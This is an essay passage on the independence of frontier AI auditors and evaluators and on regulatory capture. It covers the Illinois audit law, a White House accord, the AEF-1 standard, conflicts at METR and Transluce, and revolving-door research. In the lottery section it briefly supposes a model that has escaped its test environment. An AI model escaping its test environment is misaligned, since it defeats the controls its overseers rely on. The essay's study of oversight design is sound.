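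Illinois will require yearly audits of frontier AI developers from 2028, under a law that the law firm Morrison Foerster identified as the first state law of its kind in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The requirement ensures that audits take place, but because the developer hires the auditor, it can look for a more agreeable one each year.

A federal arrangement is due to start sooner. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page pledge named with Trump's preferred term for AI. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the companies promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive the reports. The accord creates no legal requirement.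 Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

The original pledge had no deadlines, but the White House published some on 3 December, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, are to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract.

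Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle a conflict. Two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls under review, or agree on a scope too narrow to cover the main risks. Desai runs a firm that sells such accredited assurance and would gain from rules that demand accreditation, but the omissions are real.

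| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who can replace the auditor or end access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | The plant |
| Gujarat, experiment | A random draw | A central pool | Not the plant |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | The company, on standard terms | The company, until a better model exists | The company; an oversight body could revoke accreditation |
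| Illinois law | The developer | The developer | The developer, when it next hires |
| White House accord | The company | The company | The company |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic | Anthropic and METR by agreement | METR's donors; Anthropic supplies computing credit | Anthropic, which controls access |

The Illinois law and the accord resemble the old system in Gujarat in who chooses and pays the auditor. AI auditors won't necessarily misreport on the same scale, though. The Gujarat auditors worked for low fees, and few people outside the board looked at their reports. A large audit firm has a valuable reputation to protect, and journalists and rival researchers will read whatever it publishes about a frontier developer. But fear of losing that reputation will keep the firm honest only if its errors eventually come to light, and neither the law nor the accord is known to include anything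 like the back-checks used in Gujarat.

### The evaluators' own rules

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations that assess AI systems, has proposed conditions for evaluators who work inside a developer. More than a hundred people, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, signed its open letter of 18 September 2026, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. The signatories want these evaluators to have the same access as the developer's highly privileged employees, full editorial control and a direct line to the board. They also say a developer should not own or govern its evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on what they find.

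That last condition does not cover the $250,000 in the opening example, because a flat fee doesn't depend on the findings. Next year's contract might, though. To address this, the signatories separately ask for protection from retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that evaluators can count on even after an unflattering report. They do not say where the money should come from.

The forum's more detailed standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent. The developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must disclose potential conflicts using a checklist, and must publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy. Transluce, a non-profit member of the forum, has published its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. It accepts no funding that would give the funder editorial control, holds no equity in AI developers, and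 bars staff from evaluating a developer if they work for it or have a significant financial interest in it, including through a spouse or dependant. Yet Transluce also reports that in 2025, 32 percent of its revenue came from personal donations by Anthropic employees and 6 percent from personal donations by OpenAI employees.

METR is stricter about money. It relies mainly on donations, takes no funding from AI companies, and refuses donations made by frontier developers' employees or at their direction. But it accepts large amounts of free use of the companies' models, and it needs their permission to do much of its work.

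Anthropic has adopted part of this thinking. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it calls for independent evaluators who hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially. It names METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic had announced a multi-year partnership to sell AI services to businesses and train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Anthropic's models. This appears to be the kind of commercial tie that the forum's signatories would rule out.

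### Job offers, donors and future access

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the evaluators' independence is largely a matter of appearance. He traces links among the forum's members, AI companies and charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that funds much of the work on AI risk. Wealthy people invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how the public would regard a hypothetical body called "Cleaner Futures" with similar ties to oil companies.

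People involved in the forum responded by referring him to AEF-1. He read it and published *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) on 3 December. His main complaint is about timing. The checklist asks whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or a direct competitor. Someone who left the developer last month could answer no, and so could someone with a job offer from it. Scientific journals commonly ask about a longer period. *PNAS*, for example, counts competing interests from the 48 months before an author submits a paper.

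One of Bak-Coleman's examples comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerns how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. An evaluator on the project was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet the checklist entry for simultaneous employment was "No". Bak-Coleman's point is that this entry was correct. His source for the job talks is the disclosures section of METR's report, where METR told readers more than the checklist required. The example shows a gap in the standard, but it doesn't show that METR hid anything.

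Disclosing the conflict in the final report is still a weak remedy, for the reasons the coin-jar experiments suggest. Readers can't work out how the prospect of a job affected the analysis. Under METR's own policy, staff consider whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Many probably would, at least in the parts this evaluator worked on. Taking someone off the project once job talks begin would do little harm by comparison, provided the team can spare them.

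Some of Bak-Coleman's other examples of past employment are stronger than others. A METR researcher who had recently left OpenAI contributed to a report that assessed OpenAI among others, and Bak-Coleman found no mention of the researcher's previous job in the report's checklist. METR lists the researcher among its staff, and the researcher has written publicly about the move, so the information was public but not where a reader would expect it. In another case, a person who had consulted for OpenAI on one of its models later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated the same model. Transluce's policy requires staff to report potential conflicts, but it automatically excludes only people who currently work for a developer or have a financial interest in it.

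Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 does not expressly forbid control by a competitor. In November 2026, OpenAI named as an embedded assessor the research company Goodfire, in which Anthropic had invested in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose it but does not bar the work. Nothing public indicates that Anthropic controls Goodfire. A tie to a rival could also make an assessor too harsh. That would be unfair to OpenAI and give it a reason to dismiss an accurate finding, though it would not alarm people who mainly fear lenient audits.

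Donors' stakes in developers are harder to trace. METR bans gifts from developers' employees but not from their investors. METR's list of supporters includes the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gets most of its money from Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Transluce's published percentages count only donors who worked for a developer at the time of the gift, so the 32 percent would exclude someone who left Anthropic with valuable shares and donated a month later.

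The motives of such donors are unclear. Tallinn has publicly called for a pause in the development of the most powerful systems, and many donors fund AI evaluation because they fear the technology. A donor with shares in a developer may therefore welcome a damaging report about it. Under Thompson's definition, the stake is a conflict of interest whichever way the donor leans. But a grant-maker two steps removed from a company probably influences an evaluator less than a direct employer would, and rules that treat the two alike would leave very few evaluators eligible.

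In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, published in Byline Times in September 2026, Ahmed (2026) reported that the UN's supposedly independent AI panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts". This account comes from the outlet that raised the complaint. Even if it is accurate, the acknowledged conflicts don't establish that anyone changed a conclusion to suit a donor.

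Bak-Coleman's objection about future access may be the most important, because it applies even to evaluators who take no money. METR's assessment of Anthropic required the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for more than eleven weeks, about fifteen interviews, and a good deal of internal data. METR could not repeat it without Anthropic's cooperation. An evaluator may therefore soften a finding to be invited back, and records of shareholders or donors would not reveal that incentive.

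The published report contains evidence on both sides. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, a broader power than the forum's signatories would allow, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose the redactions and did so at the top of the report. An evaluator that cared only about being invited back would be unlikely to do that. METR also said it had been free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk. But readers have to take those conclusions largely on trust, and the dispute is over how far such an evaluator can be trusted.

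It is also unclear which conclusion Anthropic would have preferred. METR estimated that the company was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, which might alarm a regulator but could please investors in a company about to sell shares to the public. Without knowing which finding would favour Anthropic, a reader has no simple way to look for bias in the result.

### Pools, public money and lotteries

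Pooled funding would stop an evaluator's income from depending on its verdicts, because no company could reduce that income by withdrawing its business. If each of the six companies in the accord paid $20 million a year into a common fund, the fund would have $120 million, twelve times the budget of the American government's testing centre. This arrangement resembles the flat wage in Tirole's workshop, except that the companies being inspected supply the money.

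Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* models its proposal on Germany's TÜV inspection bodies, which grew out of associations that boiler owners formed in the nineteenth century after a series of explosions. The owners jointly paid for the inspectors, but they also had a strong interest in strict inspection, since an explosion usually killed their own workers and wrecked their own premises. AI developers would share that interest for some accidents, but less so for harms that fall mainly on outsiders.

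If the companies run the pool, evaluators will depend on the industry as a whole instead of on one client. They might then hesitate to report a finding that embarrasses every developer, such as a flaw in a safety method that all of them use. A compulsory levy under public control would reduce this risk.

If taxes fund the evaluators, companies no longer pay them, but the evaluators then depend on the government. The American testing centre's small budget and rapid turnover of directors show how insecure that dependence can be. Governments also have secondary interests, since they buy AI systems from the developers being evaluated and many want their national companies to stay ahead of foreign rivals.

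Neither source of money determines who picks the evaluator. An evaluator with guaranteed funding may still want a prestigious assignment or a repeat one, and random assignment addresses this problem. If four qualified organisations are in the draw, each has a one in four chance of being assigned a given developer next year, whatever it reported this year, so the expected cost of an unfavourable report falls from $250,000 to zero.

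The American credit-rating industry shows how hard such a change can be to enact. Companies that issue bonds choose and pay the agencies that rate them, and this arrangement got much of the blame for the inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. In 2010 the Senate voted for a proposal by Senator Al Franken to have a board assign agencies to many of these bonds. The final law replaced it with a study, and the regulator never introduced the system. Opponents argued that an agency with guaranteed work has less reason to do it well. The objection has some force, and the Gujarat researchers addressed it by checking auditors' readings and paying for accuracy.

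A lottery also needs enough qualified entrants, which is harder to achieve in AI. Gujarat had many auditors who could all measure smoke. Few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, and they specialise, so a draw might send experts in biological risk to investigate a model that had escaped its test environment. Drawing separately within each speciality would help, but it would make every pool smaller, as would each new rule on conflicts of interest. If nobody could assess a company within four years of working there, as the *PNAS* period would suggest, many of the people who best understand its systems would be ineligible.

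A lottery also can't compel a developer to admit the assigned evaluator. In Gujarat the state required the audit, so a plant that turned away its assigned auditor would have been in breach. The accord's signatories, however, can refuse any evaluator. For random assignment to work on them, a law would have to give the assigned evaluator a right of access and limit redactions, so that evaluators don't need the developer's goodwill to be allowed back. The law would also have to provide for a second team to repeat some of the tests without warning.

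Even then, the draw only determines who applies the test. The six companies have also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for AI safety, so an evaluator with no ties to any of them would still have to use whatever standards the companies wrote.

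## Regulatory capture, and how it is shown

When companies help write the rule that an evaluator applies, critics are likely to call it regulatory capture. To tell whether they are right, an investigator has to find out why the agency adopted the rule and whether a different one would have served the public better.

### Why small groups get the rules they want

Stigler (1971) set out the best-known theory of how industries come to control regulation in *The theory of economic regulation*. He argued that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves and that it operates mainly for their benefit. The article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, but people now associate the phrase with Stigler more than with anyone else.

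Stigler began by asking what an industry could want from the state, which alone can lawfully force people to pay or to stop trading. An industry might seek a subsidy, a ban on new competitors, restrictions on substitute products or help in fixing prices. He expected most industries to prefer control over who could enter the market rather than cash, because a subsidy would attract new firms that would take a share of it. When he wrote, the American board that licensed airlines had not allowed any new major carriers since its creation in 1938.

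He then asked why voters put up with this. Limits on oil imports cost Americans at least $5 billion a year in higher prices, or about $25 per person. Hardly anyone would study energy policy, look up how their representative had voted and switch parties to save $25, but an oil refiner with millions at stake had good reason to follow every vote. Elections also decide many issues at once, so even a voter who knew about the oil limits might care more about something else.

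Politicians supply the regulation because they need votes and campaign money. A representative who refuses favours to ten large industries gives all ten a reason to back an opponent, while the many people who each save a few dollars barely notice.

Stigler's own evidence was mixed. He compared the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railways. States allowed heavier trucks where more farmers owned them and where longer rail journeys meant that trucks competed less with trains. They also allowed heavier trucks where the roads were better, which a concern for protecting the roads would explain just as well as lobbying. In a second test, he expected larger and more urban occupations to get licensing laws earlier, but over half of his estimates were not statistically significant.

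In Stigler's theory one group wins the contest for regulation. Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, showed why a regulator who wants to stay in office would not give that group everything. The regulator in his model tries to maximise a majority,

M = nf − (N − n)h,

where N is the number of voters and n the number who benefit from the regulation. The net probability that a beneficiary supports the regulator is f, and the net probability that anyone else opposes the regulator is h. Larger transfers raise both.

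Suppose a price increase of t dollars earns an industry 10t − t² million dollars. Its profit peaks at $25 million when t is 5. If each million in profit wins the regulator 1,000 votes and the higher price loses 1,000t² votes, the regulator does best at t = 2.5, where the industry earns $18.75 million. Beyond that point, each increase adds less to the industry's profit and angers customers more.

The regulator can also win over some customers by setting low prices for them and higher prices for the rest. An industry that gets only part of what it wanted may therefore still have had a lot of influence, so a compromise is poor evidence that the regulator stayed independent.

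### A test with three parts

*Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) reviewed the theories that followed and distinguished two meanings of the term. In the narrow sense, capture occurs when monopolies manipulate the agencies that are supposed to control them. The broad sense covers any influence by special interests over what the state does, including a company persuading a regulator to correct a real mistake.

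Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, add the requirement that the public loses. By their definition, capture occurs when an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges it should show three things:

- what the public interest requires, in terms specific enough that someone could prove them wrong;
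- a shift in policy away from that and towards what the industry wants;
- deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

A government agency's test protocol might leave out conversations with long, many-step tasks, where AI models do worst. To show capture, a critic might begin by arguing that a release test should cover the tasks people will use the model for. An earlier draft of the protocol that included the long tasks would show that the policy had shifted. Emails in which a developer asked the agency to remove those tasks, shortly before it did, would be evidence that the developer caused the shift.

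But the agency might have removed those tasks because it couldn't afford to run them. The protocol would be just as bad and the developer just as pleased, but the cause would be a small budget. This would be capture only if the industry had worked to keep the budget small.

In a later note that Carpenter and Moss quote, Stigler wrote instead that researchers should deduce the true purpose of a law from its effects. The economist Roger Noll pointed out that every regulation moves money from some people to others, so a search for winners will always find some.

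A decision that favours an industry can be mistaken for capture. In 1927 the US Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the band of frequencies open to broadcasters, which limited the room for new stations. Many scholars took this as a classic case of capture by existing broadcasters, but Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, summarise a study of the historical record that found essentially no evidence for it. Nobody has shown that the broadcasters applied improper pressure. They had little need to, because listeners and radio manufacturers also supported the decision, since a wider band would have raised costs and made existing broadcasts worse.

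Even a document that seems to admit capture may prove little. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the federal railway commission. He wrote that the commission could be made "of great use to the railroads" and would come to share their view as it aged. Scholars and senators have quoted the letter ever since. Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows what one observer with a stake in the matter expected, and that someone would have to examine the commission's decisions to learn whether he was right.

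Few cases pass all three parts of the test. Carpenter and Moss think the airline board comes closest, but even there they find industry action hard to prove. New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls the definition exceptionally demanding, mainly because people disagree about the public interest. Carpenter and Moss accept that their test will miss some real cases, but consider this a smaller problem than the current habit of seeing capture everywhere.

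That is a reasonable choice for a historian deciding what happened, but a government designing a new agency can require officials to publish their drafts and record their meetings with companies before anyone has proved that a company misused either. Thompson's rules on conflicts of interest likewise apply to professionals who have done nothing wrong. Such records would also make capture easier to prove or rule out later.

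### What experts and newspapers can reveal about AI

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 about industry influence on AI policy, mainly in the United States. Ten were with people from think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, five with academics and other researchers, and two with current or former congressional staff. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

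The interviewers showed each expert a table of ways in which industry can influence policy and asked what was missing and which mattered most for AI. The final list has 15 mechanisms. Agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems policymakers consider and how they think about them, came up in 15 of the interviews. A developer might present AI safety as a matter for the businesses that use its models, so that lawmakers focus on regulating those businesses. Direct advocacy such as lobbying came up in 13 interviews, influence through academics in 10 and selective control of information in 9.

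These counts measure agreement among the experts, not how often companies do these things or whether policy changes as a result. The table may also have prompted some of the answers, and the team found some of its experts through people it knew. But the experts do not seem to have been eager to find capture, since most said it had not yet happened in American AI policy. Most feared that influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to affect competition.

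The interviews also show that the first part of Carpenter and Moss' test is hard to apply to AI. The experts named 14 goals for regulation, including innovation, legal certainty and community empowerment. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but people who share that goal can still disagree about which harms matter and how much innovation to give up to avoid them. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests treating the laws Congress has passed as a guide to the public interest. This works for an agency with a detailed statute, but it helps little in judging a voluntary pledge such as the White House accord.

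Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, used news reports instead of interviews. They listed 27 patterns of corporate capture from earlier research and media reports, then looked for them in 100 articles published around four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations over the European Union's AI Act and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 instances.

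The most common patterns involved "narrative capture", such as the claim that regulation stifles innovation, and "elusion of law", which covers violations and contentious interpretations of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law. Neither is enough to establish capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense. A company's claim that a rule would stifle innovation may be true, and lawmakers may ignore it. A company that breaks a copyright law has not changed the law, although it may have captured the officials who decline to enforce it.

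The total also depends on what journalists reported. Articles about summits and legislative negotiations are likely to quote company executives on regulation, so they probably contain more of these arguments than coverage of AI in general. They would miss an unpublicized meeting that led to a change in the legislative text. The study is useful for showing the arguments and conduct that reached the press, but its count of 249 instances does not show how many policies were captured.

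Both studies suggest where a researcher could look for stronger evidence. Some of Wei and colleagues' experts described attempts to weaken the EU's AI Act by widening an exemption for open-source models and by raising the amount of computing power above which a model counts as advanced. A researcher could compare successive drafts of the Act with the dates and wording of company submissions. If officials adopted a company's wording soon after receiving it, and had no other apparent reason to make the change, that would be much better evidence that the company caused it than a tally of opinions or articles.

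### Lobbying and election money

Public records already give a good idea of how hard the industry is trying to influence policy. Wei and colleagues cite figures showing that the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120 percent in 2023, and that industry organisations hired 85 percent of them. One of the experts said that industry took part in 77 percent of the registered meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission held that year.

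These figures fit Stigler's theory, since the companies have far more at stake per person than the public does. They show what the companies did, and often what they intended, but not whether it had any effect. Some of the meetings may have given officials technical knowledge they needed, and others may have changed nothing. Wei and colleagues report that many firms that publicly support regulating general-purpose AI are much less supportive in private, so a record of what the companies requested would reveal more than a count of meetings.

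Election spending is harder to interpret. Birhane and colleagues report many significant donations to political parties by large AI companies, and the industry's spending on American elections has had mixed results. The spending may have an effect even when the industry's candidate loses, because other politicians may decide that opposing the industry isn't worth an expensive campaign. If the candidate wins and then votes as the industry hoped, the money may not be the reason, since donors tend to support people who already agree with them. Better evidence would come from a politician who changed position after a donation, or after watching a colleague lose to a well-funded opponent.

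### Strict rules, weak rules and the same accusation

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation for frontier developers in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation would require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block risky training. Axios reported in December, in *AI leaders beg*, that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture".

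This accusation follows Stigler's original theory, in which established firms seek rules that keep newcomers out. If complying with the law cost every developer $20 million a year, a developer that spends $1 billion would use 2 percent of its budget on compliance, and one that spends $50 million would use 40 percent. But if the law applied only to developers that spend more than $500 million, the smaller one would pay nothing. One of Wei and colleagues' experts doubted that regulatory barriers matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars, which few newcomers could afford anyway. Another said that developers were not seeking such barriers because they had yet to commercialise their products successfully. This second reason, given in early 2024, no longer holds for a company preparing to sell shares to the public.

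Anthropic would be an obvious suspect if such a law passed and harmed its rivals, but so far the law is only a proposal, so no policy has shifted. It is also unclear whether the public would lose, because that depends largely on how dangerous the blocked training would have been, which supporters and opponents of the plan dispute. Sacks's charge is therefore a prediction. It would gain support if the thresholds applied to Anthropic's challengers but not to Anthropic, or if officials blocked newcomers more readily than established firms.

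Critics who describe weak AI rules as capture mean what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, in which companies get regulation weakened or removed. Carpenter and Moss believe this is now probably much more common than capture that keeps out competitors. The White House accord is a plausible example, because it lets companies choose their own auditors and carries no legal penalty. But a president who already believed that AI firms should police themselves might have offered those terms without any lobbying. To prove capture, a critic would need evidence that the administration planned stricter terms before the companies intervened, or would have adopted them if the companies had not.

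In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) treats the risk of capture as a reason to pass few laws specific to AI. He argues that large technology companies would shape such laws to suit themselves, and that courts can handle most harms with general rules, such as those on fraud and negligence. Stigler's theory supports his concern, since AI companies are better organised than the people their products might harm. But the companies can also use that advantage to block laws they dislike, so leaving AI to the courts does not avoid their influence.

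Carpenter and Moss also argue that showing a rule is captured is not enough to justify abolishing it. They call capture weak if the regulation still does more good than harm, and strong if the public would be better off without it. Suppose a safety rule brings benefits of $10 billion a year and costs $4 billion, and industry influence reduces the benefits by $3 billion. The public is still $3 billion a year better off with the rule. Abolition would make sense only if influence destroyed more than $6 billion of the benefits and nobody could repair the rule. When companies have weakened a rule to save money, abolishing it may save them the remaining expense of complying.

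### When politicians control the overseer

PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) also covered the informal reporting by CAISSI's staff to the White House. It is unclear whether control by politicians counts as capture, since the White House is not an AI company and may have its own reasons for wanting control.

Research on older agencies shows why the difference matters. When the Deepwater Horizon offshore rig exploded in 2010, many people blamed industry capture of its regulator, the Minerals Management Service. A study that Moss and Carpenter summarise found that the industry did influence the agency, but that voters and legislators had also pushed it to favour the industry by giving it aims that could conflict. Another study found that political appointees affected the enforcement of mine safety rules beyond any influence from mining companies.

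CAISSI's full name also contains two aims, advancing innovation and standards. If a White House official told its staff to finish a test quickly so an American model could go on sale, the official might be acting on a sincere view of the national interest. Voters could reward or punish the president for that choice if they knew about it. Such an order would be political control, and perhaps a bad decision, but it would be capture only if companies had deliberately brought it about.

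Politicians can also use an overseer against the industry. Borges's *Regulation and Regulatory Capture* describes "toll" theories, in which officials create burdensome rules so that companies will pay to escape them. A White House that controlled CAISSI's findings could in principle threaten a developer with a bad report unless the developer made an unrelated concession. The public would again lose an honest test, but this time the developer would be a victim too.

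To tell these possibilities apart, an investigator would want to compare CAISSI's draft findings with the final versions and see who contacted the White House between the two. Outsiders can't make that comparison because the centre no longer publishes its research, and an informal reporting line may leave few records of the contacts.

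## Job moves, shared outlook and reliance on industry information

An official can come to favour an industry without being bribed or ordered to, and without anyone breaking the law. Some officials hope to work for a company they oversee. Others come to see problems as the industry does, or know only the facts that companies choose to share. Any of these can lead to regulatory capture, but each can also leave the public no worse off.

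### What employers want from former officials

The revolving door is the movement of staff between an overseeing body and the organisations it oversees. A company may hire a former official for their knowledge of the rules, for their friendships inside the agency, or as a reward for leniency. Officials who expect to be hired for their expertise have a reason to learn the job thoroughly and even to be strict, because a difficult case shows their skill. Officials who hope for a reward have a reason to be lenient. Friendships matter mostly after an official leaves, when former colleagues may give them access that others can't get.

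The prospect of a future job can influence an official even if nobody offers one. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, point out that a bribe needs an explicit agreement, which a whistleblower or an investigator can expose. Regulators who hope for a job only have to notice how the industry has treated people like them. An AI evaluator who knows that lenient predecessors got good jobs at the developer may be lenient too, and an investigator would have no offer to find.

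The value of a lobbyist's contacts is hard to separate from the value of their expertise, because people who have worked in government usually have both. But when a senator leaves office, a former aide who has become a lobbyist loses a contact and keeps the expertise. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2010), in *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, used such departures to estimate what the contact was worth. They followed American lobbyists from 1998 to 2008 and found that a former aide's revenue fell by an average of 24 percent when the senator left, or about $182,000 a year for a typical lobbyist. The fall came within six months and lasted. The study counted a contract's full value for every lobbyist who worked on it, even when several shared it, so the personal loss was probably smaller.

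The loss was concentrated among lobbyists whose former employers had sat on powerful committees, such as those that control taxes and spending. For lobbyists connected to members of the House of Representatives, who individually have less power than senators, the average effect was too small to distinguish from zero. This suggests that clients were paying for access to people in power. But the lobbyists kept about three-quarters of their revenue, which may reflect expertise or friendships with other people in Congress. The study measures what clients paid, so it can't show whether they got the laws they wanted, or whether the aides had treated future clients gently while still in government.

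### Generous patent examiners and tough prosecutors

In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) tested whether the hope of a job changes officials' decisions. They used more than a million applications to the US Patent and Trademark Office to compare how the same examiner treated a future employer and everyone else. Inventors usually hire law firms to handle their applications, and those firms like to recruit former examiners. An examiner typically earns between $75,000 and $104,000 after two years, while a new patent attorney can make as much as $160,000. The office's letters to a firm prominently display the examiner's name, so the firm knows which examiners have treated its applications generously.

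Patent examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 percent more patents to firms that later hired them. An examiner who would normally grant 60 of every 100 applications would grant about 68 to 71 from a future employer. The patent office assigns applications more or less at random within technical specialities, so examiners couldn't have produced this result by picking a firm's best applications. The extra patents also seem to have been weaker. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21 to 27 percent fewer citations from later patents, which are a common but rough measure of quality.

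An examiner might have favoured a firm out of respect for its work and later joined it for the same reason, so Tabakovic and Wollmann looked for patterns that respect would not explain. Examiners who left for a law firm had also been more generous to other firms in the same postal district, as people might be if they wanted to live there but did not know which firms would have vacancies. They also favoured firms near their old universities, while examiners who stayed at the office did not. The favouritism was strongest in years when firms were hiring. Tabakovic and Wollmann note that none of this requires an explicit deal.

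Government lawyers who later joined firms that defend clients against their old agency showed almost the opposite pattern. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) studied 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. They had worked on 284 civil cases over misleading company accounts between 1990 and 2007, and 31 percent of them left for private law firms. Those who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC had been tougher than their colleagues. Damages were 28 percent higher when a lawyer's future employer was at the 75th percentile for such work than when it was at the median, and the lawyers were also somewhat more likely to charge the chief executive.

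This fits the expertise account, since a defence firm wants people who know how the SEC wins cases. But the researchers had data only on cases where the SEC had filed charges, and the most valuable favour might be not filing them at all. They also found weaker enforcement on some measures among lawyers who worked in Washington, close to senior officials, and among those who joined firms with many former SEC staff. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, judged the research on SEC staff inconclusive.

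The patent and SEC results can both be right. An SEC lawyer could build a reputation for toughness in twenty cases and go easy in the one that mattered to a prospective employer, and the lawyer's average would still look tough. Tabakovic and Wollmann could detect such a favour because they compared each patent examiner's decisions across firms. The incentives also differ, because a lawyer who wins a large case in court gets noticed by every defence firm, whereas a junior examiner who rejects an application mainly annoys the firm that sent it.

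Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, looked for signs that banks reward lenient regulators with jobs, using about 34,000 online CVs of people who had worked for American bank regulatory agencies. They found that more regulators moved to private employers when enforcement was severe, the opposite of what we would expect if banks rewarded leniency. The researchers suggest that regulators learn complicated rules and then use that knowledge to get private jobs, which would give them a reason to make the rules too complicated rather than too weak.

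They also concede that totals like these can't rule out favours by individuals. A bank in trouble with its regulator needs staff who understand the regulator, so it would recruit them in a strict period regardless of how they had behaved in office. The patent study is better evidence on whether the hope of a job affects particular decisions. AI evaluators have some of the same reasons to be generous as patent examiners. They judge borderline cases, and there are only a handful of frontier developers to work for, so almost every evaluation concerns a possible future employer, even if the evaluator is not yet in job talks.

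### Coming to see things as the industry does

An official with no wish to change jobs may still favour an industry out of sincere agreement. Good arguments can produce that agreement, but so can influences that have little to do with the merits. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, calls such influence cultural capture and describes how it works through group identity, status and relationships. Bank regulators who used to be bankers may trust bankers as people like themselves. They may defer to executives who seem richer or cleverer than they are, and may hesitate to penalise someone they will soon meet socially.

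Kwak wanted to explain why American regulators had gone along with so much of what the financial industry wanted before the crisis that began in 2007, such as letting banks hold less capital against complex securities. Many regulators seem to have believed that freer markets would make credit cheaper and easier to get, which was a respectable view at the time. Kwak also accepts that a bad outcome doesn't prove a bad decision, because a sensible gamble can fail. This makes it hard to show that regulators acted against the public interest as they could have understood it then, even though the result hurt the public badly.

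Kwak (2016) concedes in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* that the influence itself is hard to prove. Regulatory decisions usually have several possible causes, and nobody keeps records of how many regulators' children go to school with lobbyists' children. If a former banker at an agency votes for a rule that banks like, the vote doesn't show whether the reason was loyalty, the hope of going back to a bank, or something true that the official learned there.

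*I Just Cannot Get You Out of My Head* (Veltrop and de Haan, 2014) surveyed staff at two Dutch financial supervisory agencies, where about half of the supervisors came from the industry. Those who had worked in finance were more likely to identify with the sector, thinking of it as "we". People who identified with it more strongly did their supervisory work less well, but this effect was weaker among those who also identified strongly with their profession as supervisors.

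The order of events is uncertain, since people who already admired finance may have been more likely to take jobs in it. The results also come from questionnaires, so they don't show that any bank escaped a penalty. Researchers have also tried to measure relationships more directly. *Beyond the Revolving Door*, for instance, treats how close financial firms are to regulators as something to map across a network of social ties. Closeness alone would not show whether a regulator's friend in the industry was persuasive or well informed.

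Wei and colleagues included Kwak's three mechanisms in their list for AI policy. Sharing developers' outlook need not make overseers lenient, because many people who work for developers are afraid of what they are building. But it could narrow what overseers look for. A team made up entirely of people who worry about AI systems escaping control might test rigorously for that and give less attention to, say, discrimination in hiring.

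### When companies supply the facts

An independent-minded official still needs information, and the company often holds most of it. Suppose a developer tests a safeguard in ten ways, the safeguard fails three of the tests, and the developer accurately reports only the seven it passed. A regulator has no reason to ask about the other three unless they know that there were ten. If they do know, they can assume the worst about the missing results and ask for them, which gives the developer a reason to include them from the start. A rule that makes companies register their tests before running them would therefore help more than a rule against false statements.

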